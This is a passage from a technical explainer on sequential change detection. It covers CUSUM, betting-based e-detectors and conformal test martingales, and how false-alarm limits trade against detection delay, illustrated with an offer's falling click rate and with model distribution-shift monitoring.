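| CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts | Old and new rates | Constant | One number |
| Adaptive CUSUM | Old rate | Constant | A few numbers |
| Full GLR (Besson and colleagues) | Neither rate | Grows with the history | Grows with the history |
| Window-limited GLR | Old rate and smallest change of interest | Proportional to $w$ | Last $w$ observations |

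Wang and Xie cite an exact generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) method for one-parameter distributions when the rate before the change is known. The computation per observation grows only with the logarithm of the number of past observations.

CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts also need a formula for the probability of each observation. For clicks, the click rate gives this formula, but the amount a visitor spends may not follow any known distribution. For such data, Shin and colleagues replace the likelihood ratios with e-processes, which are measures of evidence that require weaker assumptions, such as a known range for the rewards.

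## How do martingale-based monitors work?

Martingale-based monitors replace the likelihood ratio with a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation, at odds that give no advantage if the null is true. A large gain is therefore evidence against the null. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach testing by betting.

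### A bet that offer A has declined

Suppose the null hypothesis is that at least 60% of visitors still click offer A. The gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.75 whenever a visitor ignores A, and it halves whenever a visitor clicks. At a click rate of exactly 60%, the expected factor is

0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At 70% the expected factor is 0.875, and the gambler loses on average. No rate that the null allows favours the gambler. If A has fallen to 30%, however, the expected factor is 1.375.

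The gambler stakes all the money every time, so the factors multiply, and the average logarithm of the factor sets the growth rate. At a click rate of 30%, this average is 0.7 ln 1.75 + 0.3 ln 0.5, or about 0.184 per visitor, so the gambler reaches 20 units after about 16 visitors. In the 29 invented responses from the previous section, a gambler who starts right after the fall has 19.2 units after 12 visitors and passes 20 at the fifteenth.

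While A's rate is exactly 60%, the gambler's wealth $M_t$ is a test martingale. It starts at one, never becomes negative, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \text{the first } t-1 \text{ observations}] = M_{t-1}.$$

At higher click rates the expected wealth falls, so the wealth is a test supermartingale. The rule against negative wealth matters because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and almost always finish ahead.

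### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in such a game is unlikely ever to become rich. If the null is true, then for any threshold $b$,

$$P(M_t \ge b \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{b}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $b$ units or after $T$ visitors, whichever comes first. Choosing when to quit cannot turn a fair game into a favourable one, so the expected wealth at that moment is at most 1. The gambler has at least $b$ units in runs that reach the threshold and at least zero in the rest, so the expected wealth is at least $b$ times the probability of reaching the threshold. That probability is therefore at most $1/b$. The bound holds for every $T$, so it also covers monitoring without end.

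With a threshold of 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the site checks the wealth after every visitor for years.

At a click rate of 60%, the gambler's wealth shrinks by about 17% per visitor in a typical run. Expected wealth is still one because a few very lucky runs raise the average.

### Choosing the bet

Many bets are fair when the click rate is 60%. One multiplies the money by 2.5 if the visitor ignores A and by 0 if the visitor clicks. If the click rate falls to 30%, this bet's expected factor is 1.75, higher than the first bet's 1.375, but the gambler still loses everything at the first click. Statisticians therefore choose the bet whose factor has the largest expected logarithm. Ramdas and colleagues explain that if the old and new distributions are both known, this factor is the likelihood ratio. The first bet's factors, 1.75 and 0.5, are the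 likelihood ratios 0.7/0.4 and 0.3/0.6, and their logarithms are the CUSUM scores in the previous section.

A bet designed for a fall to 30% slowly loses money if A falls only to 45%. The gambler can hedge by putting half the money on that bet and half on one designed for 45%, with factors of 1.375 and 0.75. The total is always at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned. Based on average growth, hedging therefore delays the alarm by at most about 4 visitors if A falls to 30% and about 15 if it falls to 45%. The gambler can also adjust each bet based on earlier outcomes. A poor choice of bets delays detection, but Ville's inequality still limits false alarms.

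### E-processes

For some null hypotheses, no single bet can make money. Suppose the site wants to test whether A's click rate is constant, without specifying the rate. The bet must then not favour the gambler, whatever the rate is. If the rate is near 100%, almost everyone clicks, so the factor for a click can't exceed 1. If the rate is near zero, almost everyone ignores A, so the factor for ignoring A can't exceed 1 either, and the gambler can't gain from either outcome.

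One solution is to play a separate game against each possible rate and count only the lowest wealth. Suppose 60 of A's first 100 visitors click and 30 of the next 100 do, and a gambler happens to bet as if the rate were 60% and then 30%. The constant rate that best fits all 200 responses is 45%, and in the game against it, a starting stake of 1 grows to about 10,300. The gambler ends with more in every other game, so the data are strong evidence against every constant rate.

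The lowest wealth across the games is an e-process. By definition, an e-process is a nonnegative process $E$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_\tau]\le 1$$

for every distribution $P$ in the null and every stopping time $\tau$, meaning every rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far. The lowest wealth meets this condition because it can't exceed the wealth in the game against the true rate. Ville's inequality holds for e-processes too, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove it with the same quitting argument.

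### A new gambler for every observation

A gambler who starts betting at the first visitor is slow to react to a later change. In the 29 invented responses, this gambler has only 0.15 units left when A's rate falls after visitor 10, and 11.6 units at visitor 29. A gambler who starts betting when the rate falls has 79 units by then.

Shin and colleagues therefore start a new gambler, with one fresh unit, at every observation. Let $\Lambda_n^{(j)}$ be the wealth after $n$ observations of the gambler who started at observation $j$. The Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector adds up the wealth of all the gamblers, while the CUSUM e-detector takes the richest:

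$$M_n^{\mathrm{SR}}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Lambda_n^{(j)},\qquad M_n^{\mathrm{CU}}=\max_{1\le j\le n}\Lambda_n^{(j)}.$$

If all the gamblers place the same bet, the site only has to store one number for each detector. It can update that number as the classical procedures do, but with the betting factor instead of the likelihood ratio.

An e-detector is any nonnegative process with $\mathbb{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ at every stopping time while nothing has changed. In betting terms, the gamblers together can't expect to have more than they paid in. After the 29 responses, they have paid in 29 units and hold 691. If the site raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches $b$, then $M$ is at least $b$ at that moment, so the expected number of observations before a false alarm, called the average run length (ARL), is also at least $b$.

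The CUSUM version uses the wealth of the richest gambler, which never exceeds the total, so the same threshold is also safe for it. With that threshold, CUSUM never raises an alarm earlier than the sum does, and often raises it later. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum unless the site knows enough about the data before the change to justify a lower CUSUM threshold.

#### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

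An ARL guarantee allows false alarms eventually. To limit the probability of ever having one, the site can divide a single unit among all the gamblers in advance, for example by giving $1/(j(j+1))$ to the gambler who starts at visitor $j$. These shares add up to one, and the total, including money not yet in play, is a test martingale or supermartingale. A gambler who starts at visitor 1,001 receives only about a millionth of a unit. After a fall to 30%, that share takes about 75 visitors to grow to one unit at the average growth rate.

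#### Which detection rules are e-detectors?

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proved that e-detectors offer more protection than an ARL guarantee alone. If $T$ is the time of the alarm and $\sigma$ is any stopping time, then while nothing has changed,

$$P(T\le\sigma)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{b}.$$

With a threshold of 10,000, the probability of a false alarm among the first 100 observations is at most 1%. An ARL of 10,000 alone does not guarantee this, because a rule that raises an alarm at the first observation half the time, and at observation 20,000 otherwise, has the same ARL.

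Conversely, every alarm rule that satisfies this inequality for all stopping times, and so protects against early false alarms, comes from some e-detector and a threshold. The theorem doesn't help a designer find a good rule, because its proof builds the e-detector from the rule itself. The e-detector stays at zero until the rule raises its alarm, then jumps to $b$. Ramdas also defines a weaker class of detectors that covers every rule with a guaranteed ARL, but an average of two such detectors may not be valid.

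### Rewards with a known range

The bet against A multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1-1.25\,(X-0.6),$$

where $X$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The formula also works when $X$ takes values in between. Suppose $X$ is the amount a visitor spends, as a share of some maximum. A visitor who spends nothing multiplies the gambler's money by 1.75, one who spends half the maximum by 1.125, and one who spends the maximum by 0.5. The expected factor depends only on the mean of $X$, and it is at most 1 as long as that mean is at least 0.6. The site needs to know the range of the rewards but not how they are distributed.

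For a general mean $\theta$, the factor is $1+\lambda(X-\theta)$, with $\lambda$ between $-1/(1-\theta)$ and $1/\theta$ so that wealth can't become negative. This bet is fair whenever the expected reward, given the past, is $\theta$ (Saha and Ramdas, 2026, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*). The rewards can therefore depend on one another, and their distribution can vary over time.

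Shin and colleagues applied such bets to the point differences in games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points. The null hypothesis was that the team lost by at least one point per game on average, and they looked for a change to winning by more than one point on average. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

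Detection may be only slightly slower when nothing but the range of the rewards is known. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) measures how hard a change is to detect by the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation, between the new distribution and any distribution in the null. This divergence sets a lower limit on the detection delay for any detector with a very high ARL, and the paper presents a detector for bounded rewards that reaches the limit. For a fall in clicks from 60% to 30%, the smallest divergence is 0.184, the same as the growth rate of the bet designed for that fall. To a first approximation, then, allowing for every distribution on the range with a mean of at least 0.6 does not slow detection in this example.

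### When the old rate is unknown

These bets all need a reference value such as 60%. Saha and Ramdas developed a detector that doesn't. Any rate could hold before the change and any other rate after it, so the possible distributions before and after overlap. For each candidate constant rate $\theta$, they start a new gambler at every observation and add up the gamblers' wealth. The detector is the lowest of these totals:

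$$D_n=\inf_\theta\sum_{s=1}^{n}M_{s:n}^{\theta},$$

where $M_{s:n}^{\theta}$ is the wealth at observation $n$ of the gambler who began betting against $\theta$ at observation $s$. If A's rate falls from 60% to 30% after many showings, gamblers who started early have already made money against a constant rate of 30%, and those who start after the fall make money against 60%. While the rate stays constant, $D_n$ can't exceed the total in the game against the true rate, so the usual ARL guarantee applies.

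The overlap makes early changes hard to detect. If A's rate drops from 60% to 30% after only a few showings, the data fit a constant rate almost as well as if the rate had been 30% from the start. Saha and Ramdas's proofs of fast detection therefore apply to changes that follow a long enough history. The GLR test in the previous section has the same limitation for the same reason.

### Betting on ranks

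A conformal test martingale also tests for change without a reference value. It shows the gambler only how each new observation ranks among the earlier ones. Its null hypothesis is exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable, so the site doesn't need to know the click rate or the range of the observations. However, a harmless weekly cycle breaks exchangeability, a problem covered in a later section.

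Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the construction. The site first gives each observation a score $\alpha_i$, such as the amount a visitor spends or the error of a model's prediction. It then ranks the newest score among all scores so far and converts the rank to a p-value,

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n:\alpha_i<\alpha_n\}+u_n\,\#\{i\le n:\alpha_i=\alpha_n\}}{n},$$

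where # counts observations and $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If four visitors spend $12, $30, $18 and $25 and the fifth spends $9, no score is lower and only the new score itself is tied, so the p-value falls at random between 0 and 0.2. If a sixth visitor spends $20, three of the six scores are lower, and the p-value is between 0.50 and 0.67.

Under exchangeability, the newest observation is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were. The p-values are therefore independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gambler can bet with any nonnegative function whose average over that interval is 1, such as $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$. With this function, the gambler wins money on high p-values if $\epsilon$ is positive and on low ones if it is negative.

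Vovk and colleagues use a strategy called the Simple Jumper. It starts with a third of the money on $\epsilon=1$, a third on $\epsilon=-1$ and a third held back. Before each observation, it takes 1% of the money from each part and redistributes it equally among the three. This prevents any part from shrinking to nothing while the others grow, much as weight sharing in EXP3.S does for the weights of the arms.

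They tested the method by training a model to predict the quality of white wines from 11 measurements. They then fed the monitor about 1,100 more white wines, followed by 1,599 red ones. The monitor scored each wine by the difference between its actual and predicted quality. The gambler's wealth began to climb steeply soon after the first red wine and reached about $10^{70}$. They ran three versions of the monitor, each trained on different parts of the data. If the site retrains when the wealth in any of the three reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 3%.

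The choice of score affects which changes the monitor can detect. The wine monitor's wealth grew more slowly when it used the size of the prediction error without its sign. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that reducing data to a score generally discards information about the change, unless the score preserves the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights the comparison so that the monitor can adapt to mild changes in a model's inputs and raise an alarm for more harmful ones.

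#### Losses during a long quiet period

Like any martingale that bets from the start of monitoring, a conformal martingale tends to lose wealth while nothing changes. Vovk and colleagues suggest a conformal CUSUM, which raises an alarm when wealth has risen far enough above its lowest earlier value.

Measuring wealth from its lowest point isn't always enough. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which a gambler divides the money between a mild bet and a stronger one in the opposite direction. Before the change both lose, but the mild bet loses more slowly, so almost all the remaining money is soon on it. If the stronger bet is the right one after the change, almost no money is left on it to multiply, and the detection delay grows in proportion to the length of the history. They solve this by starting new gamblers who divide their money afresh among all the bets.

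### Contamination of the comparison pool

Even with restarts, changed data gradually come to look normal, because the monitor adds them to the pool against which it ranks later observations. In one version of the wine test, wealth stopped growing after about 900 red wines.

Offer A shows how fast this happens. When the scores are clicks, ties account for much of the ranking. After a long run at 60%, a click receives a random p-value between 0.4 and 1, and a visitor who ignores A receives one between 0 and 0.4. The average is 0.5. Right after a fall to 30%, it drops to 0.35. With $n$ old showings and $m$ new ones in the pool, the gap between 0.5 and the average p-value is

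$$0.15\,\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If A has 100 old showings, the gap halves after 100 new ones. If it has 1,000, the gap is still 0.136 after 100 new showings, and a good bettor would usually have detected such a large fall by then. Contamination therefore does the most harm when the change is early or small.

Conformal test martingales cannot detect a change that comes before the first observation, because the observations themselves then contain no change. In simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), they did not grow when a harmful shift was present from the start. When the shift came slightly later, they detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although the shift reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10%.

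#### Why a fixed reference set needs a penalty

If every new observation is ranked against the same fixed set of old ones, any quirk in that set affects every p-value. Suppose the site uses 100 showings of A as its reference set, and by chance 66 of those visitors clicked although the true rate is 60%. New visitors will tend to click less often than the reference visitors, so their p-values average 0.47 instead of 0.5 even though nothing has changed. A gambler who learns this can keep winning, and would reach 20 units after roughly 600 visitors.

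Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, make the gambler pay for this uncertainty. Before scaling, their betting factor is

$$1+\eta\,(\hat p-0.5)-|\eta|\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the $n$ reference scores that are no higher than the new one, and $\eta$ is the size and direction of the bet. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reference set's share is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share at every possible score. The gambler can therefore profit only from deviations too large to be explained by error in the reference set. The method is called conditional because its false-alarm limit applies to the site's particular reference set, unless that set's error exceeds $\varepsilon$ at some score.

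The penalty $\varepsilon$ that provides this protection shrinks as the number of reference observations, $n$, grows. With $\delta$ = 0.1, it is 0.122 for 100 observations and 0.039 for 1,000. If the site breaks ties at random, a fall in A's click rate from 60% to 30% moves the average p-value by 0.15, which is well above the penalty for 1,000 observations but only slightly above the penalty for 100. Even with 1,000 observations, the gambler can't count on a profit if A's rate falls by less than about 8 percentage points. In tests with images, Shaer and colleagues' method did better than the standard one only with about 500 or more reference observations.

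Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) point out in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that the overall probability of a false alarm, including the unlucky reference sets, is guaranteed only to be at most $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\delta$, which is higher than the stated level of $\alpha$. With Shaer and colleagues' usual settings of $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\delta$ = 0.1, this bound is 14.5%.

The penalty also drains the gambler's money before a change, because every bet incurs it, win or lose. Shaer and colleagues limit the loss by skipping small bets, which requires choosing a cutoff in advance. Liu, Prinster and Orabona instead treat the choice of bet as an investment in three assets: cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones. They split the initial money among investors who hold cash at first, and a new one starts investing at each observation. Their method has no betting parameters to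 tune.

#### Predicting the next rank exactly

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to keep the reference set fixed without a penalty. The $n$ reference values divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that new observation $t$ falls in gap $j$, given where the previous ones fell, is exactly

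$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new observations in that gap. With nine reference values, the first new observation has a 1-in-10 chance of landing in any given gap. If it lands in the lowest gap, the next one has a 2-in-11 chance of landing there too, because the first suggests that this gap covers more of the distribution than the others. The gambler bets against these probabilities, so the game is fair without any penalty. The false-alarm limit is then exactly $\alpha$, averaged over the possible reference sets.

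Shaer and colleagues' bet responds only to a shift in the average rank. If very small and very large purchases both become more common, the average rank may not change. Kuang and Xia add a second bet on whether observations fall near the middle or in the tails. In their tests, this second bet detected symmetric changes that the conditional method almost always missed.

The evidence still fades with a fixed reference set. In Kuang and Xia's method, if the data differ from the reference set from the start of monitoring, the expected gain from new observation $t$ shrinks in proportion to $(n+1)/(n+t)$. This happens because the method raises the probability it assigns to an interval between reference values as more observations fall in it. The gap shrinks at almost exactly the same rate when new showings of A contaminate the pool.

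Kuang and Xia proved that if a test works for every distribution, the number of reference observations limits its probability of detecting a change. The test must rarely raise an alarm when the reference set and the new data both come from the changed distribution, so it can detect the change only as reliably as the reference set can be told apart from one drawn from that distribution. Suppose the site has 20 reference showings of A from when its click rate was 60%, and the rate has already fallen to 30% when monitoring begins. Twenty showings would bring ten or more clicks almost 5% of the time at a 30% rate and 87% of the time at a 60% rate. No such test with a 5% false-alarm limit can therefore detect the fall with a probability much above 87%, however long it runs.

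### When the learner chooses which arm to watch

A bandit learner uses past rewards to decide which arm to show next, and this can bias an arm's average, as when an unlucky start makes the site drop A for good. A betting test avoids this bias. The site bets on A only when it shows A, and otherwise leaves the money alone:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}M_{t-1}\,\{1-1.25\,(X_t-0.6)\} & \text{if the site shows A,}\\ M_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

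As long as A's rate is at least 60%, the expected factor given the past is at most 1 in the first case and exactly 1 in the second. Ville's inequality therefore holds whatever rule the learner uses to choose arms. Ramdas and colleagues regard the freedom to switch experiments from one round to the next as an intrinsic part of the game.

The null must still hold for the visitors who see the offer. In the earlier example with two types of customers, A draws clicks from 80% of returning customers and 20% of new ones. If the learner starts showing A only to new customers, A's click rate drops to 20%, and the gambler grows rich even though customers' behavior hasn't changed. The site should then bet separately on each type of customer, against a null of 80% for returning customers and 20% for new ones.

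Conformal monitors need a slightly different argument, because their gambler uses only ranks, while the learner uses the rewards themselves. Suppose A's rewards are independent draws from one distribution, written in advance on a long list. The learner decides only when to read the next entry. A conformal test martingale that runs through the whole list has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and stopping partway can't increase that chance.

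For ARL-type guarantees, it makes sense to count showings instead of visitors. Ramdas's 2026 theorem allows this if the detector updates only when the site collects a sample. The probability of a false alarm by any stopping time is then at most the expected number of samples divided by the threshold $b$. If $b$ is 10,000 and the site shows B to one visitor in 20, the probability of a false alarm about B among the first 20,000 visitors is at most 10%. But if the site never shows B, the money staked on a change in B stays at one unit, however much B improves.

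## How are false alarms traded against speed of detection?

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. How favorable this tradeoff is depends on how the site counts false alarms and measures delay. Statisticians use several measures of each, and a guarantee under one measure can provide little assurance under another.

### Counting false alarms

Write $\tau$ for the observation at which the alarm comes and $\nu$ for the last observation before the change, with $\nu=\infty$ if nothing ever changes. Three criteria are in common use:

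$$\mathrm{ARL}=\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau],\qquad \mathrm{PFA}=P_\infty(\tau<\infty),\qquad P_\infty(\tau\le T).$$

The measures of false alarms are the average run length, the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the probability of raising one within $T$ observations.

A detector with a finite ARL is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because if even 1% of runs never produced one, the average waiting time would be infinite. According to results that Ramdas cites, the waiting time is roughly exponential for many detectors with high thresholds. Such a detector with an ARL of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 observations, 63% in the first 10,000 and over 99.99% in the first 100,000.

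A guarantee on the average run length (ARL) to a false alarm is acceptable when a false alarm does little harm and the site can recover from it. A bandit learner that restarts needlessly loses some clicks and has to relearn what it knew, so it makes sense to limit how often this happens. An ARL is a poor guarantee if an alarm takes a medical model out of service. It is also too weak for regret proofs. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) notes that bandit methods which restart after each detection achieve the best regret rates only if false alarms and long delays are both improbable over the whole run.

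### Measuring delay

The average delay $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\tau-\nu\mid\tau>\nu]$ depends on when the change comes, so theorists usually take the worst case. Moshe Pollak's measure, from 1985, uses the least favourable change-point. Gary Lorden's, from 1971, also assumes the least favourable observations before the change:

$$J_P=\sup_\nu\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[\tau-\nu\mid\tau>\nu],\qquad J_L=\sup_\nu\,\operatorname{ess\,sup}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[(\tau-\nu)^+\mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu].$$

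For CUSUM, the least favourable history is one that leaves the statistic at zero. According to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), Lorden's measure, $J_L$, suits changes that may depend on the data so far, as when a rival cuts its price because offer A is doing well. Pollak's measure assumes that the cause of the change is unrelated to the observations, as with a public holiday. If the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM has the smallest $J_L$ of any detector with the same ARL.

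An average delay can hide missed changes. The stricter block rule from the first section, which raises an alarm at 5 or fewer clicks in 20 showings, detects a fall from 60% to 30% after 48 showings on average. But it misses 34% of such falls in the first 40 showings, and 7% in the first 100. If the fall is due to a rival's sale that lasts only 40 showings, a later alarm is useless. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes this objection to average-delay criteria. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) instead maximizes the probability of an alarm within a fixed window after the change, for a given minimum ARL. Huang and Veeravalli use latency, the number of observations within which a change is detected with a stated high probability. For a probability of at least 95%, the block rule's latency is 120 showings.

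### The classical limit

The argument by which Ram and Ramdas derive the minimum delay for a given ARL is easy to follow informally.

Suppose a detector has an ARL of $\gamma$, and divide its run into blocks of $f$ observations. In at least one block, the chance of a false alarm, given none earlier, must be at most $f/\gamma$. If it were higher in every block, false alarms would come sooner than $\gamma$ on average. Now let the change come at the start of that block. To detect it within the block, the detector must respond to most of the sequences that the new distribution produces. The old distribution can produce the same sequences, but a typical one is $e^{fD}$ times less probable under it, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. The chance of a false alarm in the block is therefore at least about $e^{-fD}$. Both conditions can hold only if

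$$e^{-fD}\lesssim\frac{f}{\gamma},\qquad\text{or}\qquad f\gtrsim\frac{\ln\gamma-\ln f}{D}.$$

For a very large $\gamma$, the term $\ln f$ becomes negligible, and the minimum delay is about $\ln\gamma/D$.

When A falls from 60% to 30%, $D$ is 0.184, so 20 typical responses after the fall are about 40 times less probable without it. A detector that catches nearly every such fall within 20 showings must therefore raise a false alarm in at least about one block in 40, or once every 800 showings. The formula gives these delays for three falls:

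| Fall in A's click rate | $D$ | ARL 1,000 | ARL 10,000 | ARL 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 0.184 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| 60% to 45% | 0.046 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| 60% to 55% | 0.0051 | 1,300 | 1,800 | 2,700 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer delays detection of a halved rate by only 25 more showings. The size of the change affects the delay far more, because for small changes the delay grows with the inverse square of the change. A detector with an ARL of 10,000 needs about 1,800 showings to detect a fall to 55%, and it has about a 16% chance of raising an alarm within that many showings if nothing has changed.

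These minimum delays are approximations for high ARLs, and a detector can have a shorter delay at moderate ones. Keeping the term $\ln f$ lowers the minimum for a fall to 30% at an ARL of 10,000 from 50 showings to about 31. CUSUM with a threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.2 has a delay of roughly 50 showings, and this threshold guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 without any simulation. The true ARL is higher, so a site that can simulate its data can use a lower threshold.

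Detectors designed with less information about the data take longer to detect a change. Saha and Ramdas tested their detector, which requires neither the old mean nor the new one, on normally distributed data whose mean rose after 500 observations. With a threshold of 1,000, it took an average of 17.3 observations to detect a rise of one standard deviation, compared with 13.8 from the formula. For a rise of two standard deviations, the figures were 5.2 and 3.5.

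### The price of a limit that holds for ever

Under an ARL guarantee, the detection delay doesn't depend on how long the data were stable before the change. If the detector must instead keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below, say, 5%, the delay grows with the length of the stable period, because the 5% has to cover all future data and each new stretch gets a smaller share of it.

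Liu and colleagues, whose monitor treats betting as an investment in three assets, proved that the delay must then grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. Their proof also counts blocks. Between observations $t$ and $2t$ there are about $t/d$ separate windows of length $d$. The chances of a false alarm in all these windows add up to at most $\alpha$, so in some window the chance is at most about $\alpha d/t$. If the change comes at the start of that window, the detector can catch it there only if $dD$ is at least about $\ln(t/\alpha d)$. The theorem states that for any detector that satisfies the limit, even one that knows both distributions,

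$$\max_{t\le\nu\le 2t}\mathbb{E}_\nu[(\tau-\nu)^+]\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{4D}\ln\frac{t}{\alpha}-O(\ln\ln t).$$

The factor of 4 makes this bound weaker than the one from the informal argument. Saha and Ramdas proved a bound without this factor for detectors that must, with high probability, catch a change within $d$ observations, no matter when it occurs.

For the fall from 60% to 30% and a 5% false-alarm limit, the leading term of the detection delay, $\ln(t/\alpha)/D$, is 54 showings after 1,000 quiet ones, 66 after 10,000 and 91 after a million. Each tenfold increase in the quiet period adds about 12.5 showings. A detector with an ARL of 10,000 needs about 50 showings however long the quiet period lasts, but it would raise about 100 false alarms during a million quiet showings.

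CUSUM can satisfy such a limit if its threshold rises over time. Huang and Veeravalli use the threshold

$$\ln\!\left(\zeta(r)\,\frac{n^{r}}{\alpha}\right),\qquad r>1,$$

where $n$ is the number of observations so far and $\zeta(r)$ is the sum of $1/i^{r}$ over all positive integers $i$. With $r$ = 1.1 and a 5% limit, the threshold is 13.0 after 1,000 showings and 15.5 after 10,000. CUSUM then takes about 70 and 84 showings to detect the fall.

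For a betting monitor that divides one unit of money among its gamblers, the delay depends on how it sets their shares. Liu and colleagues give the gambler who starts at observation $s$ a share of

$$\ln 2\left(\frac{1}{\ln(s+1)}-\frac{1}{\ln(s+2)}\right).$$

These shares shrink only slightly faster than $1/s$. After 1,000 observations, the next gambler gets about 14 times as much as under the $1/(j(j+1))$ rule from the previous section, so a fall in A to 30% is detected about 15 showings sooner. After a million observations, the share is about 3,600 times as large, and the fall is detected about 45 showings sooner.

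The limit can also make a detector permanently miss an early change. If A's rate falls from 60% to 30% after five showings, a site that doesn't know the old rate can hardly tell the fall from a constant rate of 30%, for which the detector must almost never raise an alarm. A bound proved by Saha and Ramdas implies that no detector with a 5% limit has more than a 55% chance of ever detecting this fall. Because some changes are never detected, the expected delay is infinite, so Saha and Ramdas state their results as delays that hold with high probability.

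### Delays after long quiet periods

Liu and colleagues compared their monitor with the conditional conformal martingale of Shaer and colleagues and with a standard one that ranks each score against all earlier scores. All three had a 5% limit on false alarms. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, normally distributed scores either jumped or began to drift after up to 4,000 quiet observations. In a third test, the scores measured an image classifier's uncertainty. The monitors saw up to 8,000 clean photographs, followed by photographs with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur. The median delays were as follows, with 1,000 reference scores for the jump and the photographs and 2,000 for the drift:

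| Change | Quiet observations before it | Liu and colleagues | Conditional | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of one standard deviation | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Slow drift | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| | 1,000 | 42 | 85 | 78 |
| | 8,000 | 51 | 245 | 264 |

For the jump, the conditional monitor's delay grew by about 43 observations for every 1,000 observations in the quiet period. The new monitor's delay grew by 3.8 observations each time the quiet period became $e$ (about 2.7) times as long, consistent with the logarithmic growth that theory predicts. A bettor who knew when the jump would come and which constant bet would do best needed about 11 observations to detect it.

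The older monitors had lost little money by the time of the jump, when their median wealth was still at least about 37% of its starting value. They were slow because of their own belief inertia. They learn how much to bet from past results, and after a long quiet period they were betting almost nothing.

The older methods did better in some settings. With no quiet period before the change, one of them, the conditional monitor, detected larger jumps one observation sooner than the new monitor. In the photograph test with no quiet period, the new monitor was faster, but much of its lead came from the older monitors' warm-up of about 50 rounds, during which they place no bets. After 125 clean photographs, the conditional monitor detected the change in 28 observations and the new monitor in 33.

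The standard monitor also did better with a small reference set. With only 100 reference photographs, and after 8,000 clean observations, it detected every corruption within 2,000 observations, while the new monitor missed 8%. The new monitor had a shorter median delay (115 observations against 251) but a longer mean delay (at least 398 against 297). Unlike the standard monitor, it applies a penalty for uncertainty in the reference set, and this penalty can be larger than the signal from a mild corruption.

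The comparison included no detector with an ARL guarantee, so it doesn't show how much the stricter limit slows detection in practice. The new monitor also needs a lot of memory for long runs. Even the faster version of its algorithm needed 7.8 gigabytes for 12,000 observations, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a machine with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000.

### Monitoring many arms

With ARL-type guarantees, the bound on the probability of a false alarm doesn't grow with the number of offers on a site, because each visitor sees only one offer and so updates only one detector. Suppose each offer has an e-detector with a threshold of 10,000. By the inequality that Ramdas proved, the probability of a false alarm about a given offer is at most its expected number of showings divided by 10,000. The showings of all the offers add up to the number of visitors, so the probability of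 any false alarm among the first 500 visitors is at most 500/10,000, or 5%, whether the site has two offers or 20.

The number of detectors does matter when the limit applies to each detector's chance of ever raising a false alarm. Twenty independent detectors with a 5% limit each could have up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among them keeps the overall chance within 5%, but adds ln 20/0.184, or about 16 showings, to the delay in detecting a fall to 30%. The same correction is necessary under an ARL guarantee if every visitor updates every detector, as when a site tracks 20 measures of each visit. With 1,000 measures, the correction adds about 38 observations to the delay.

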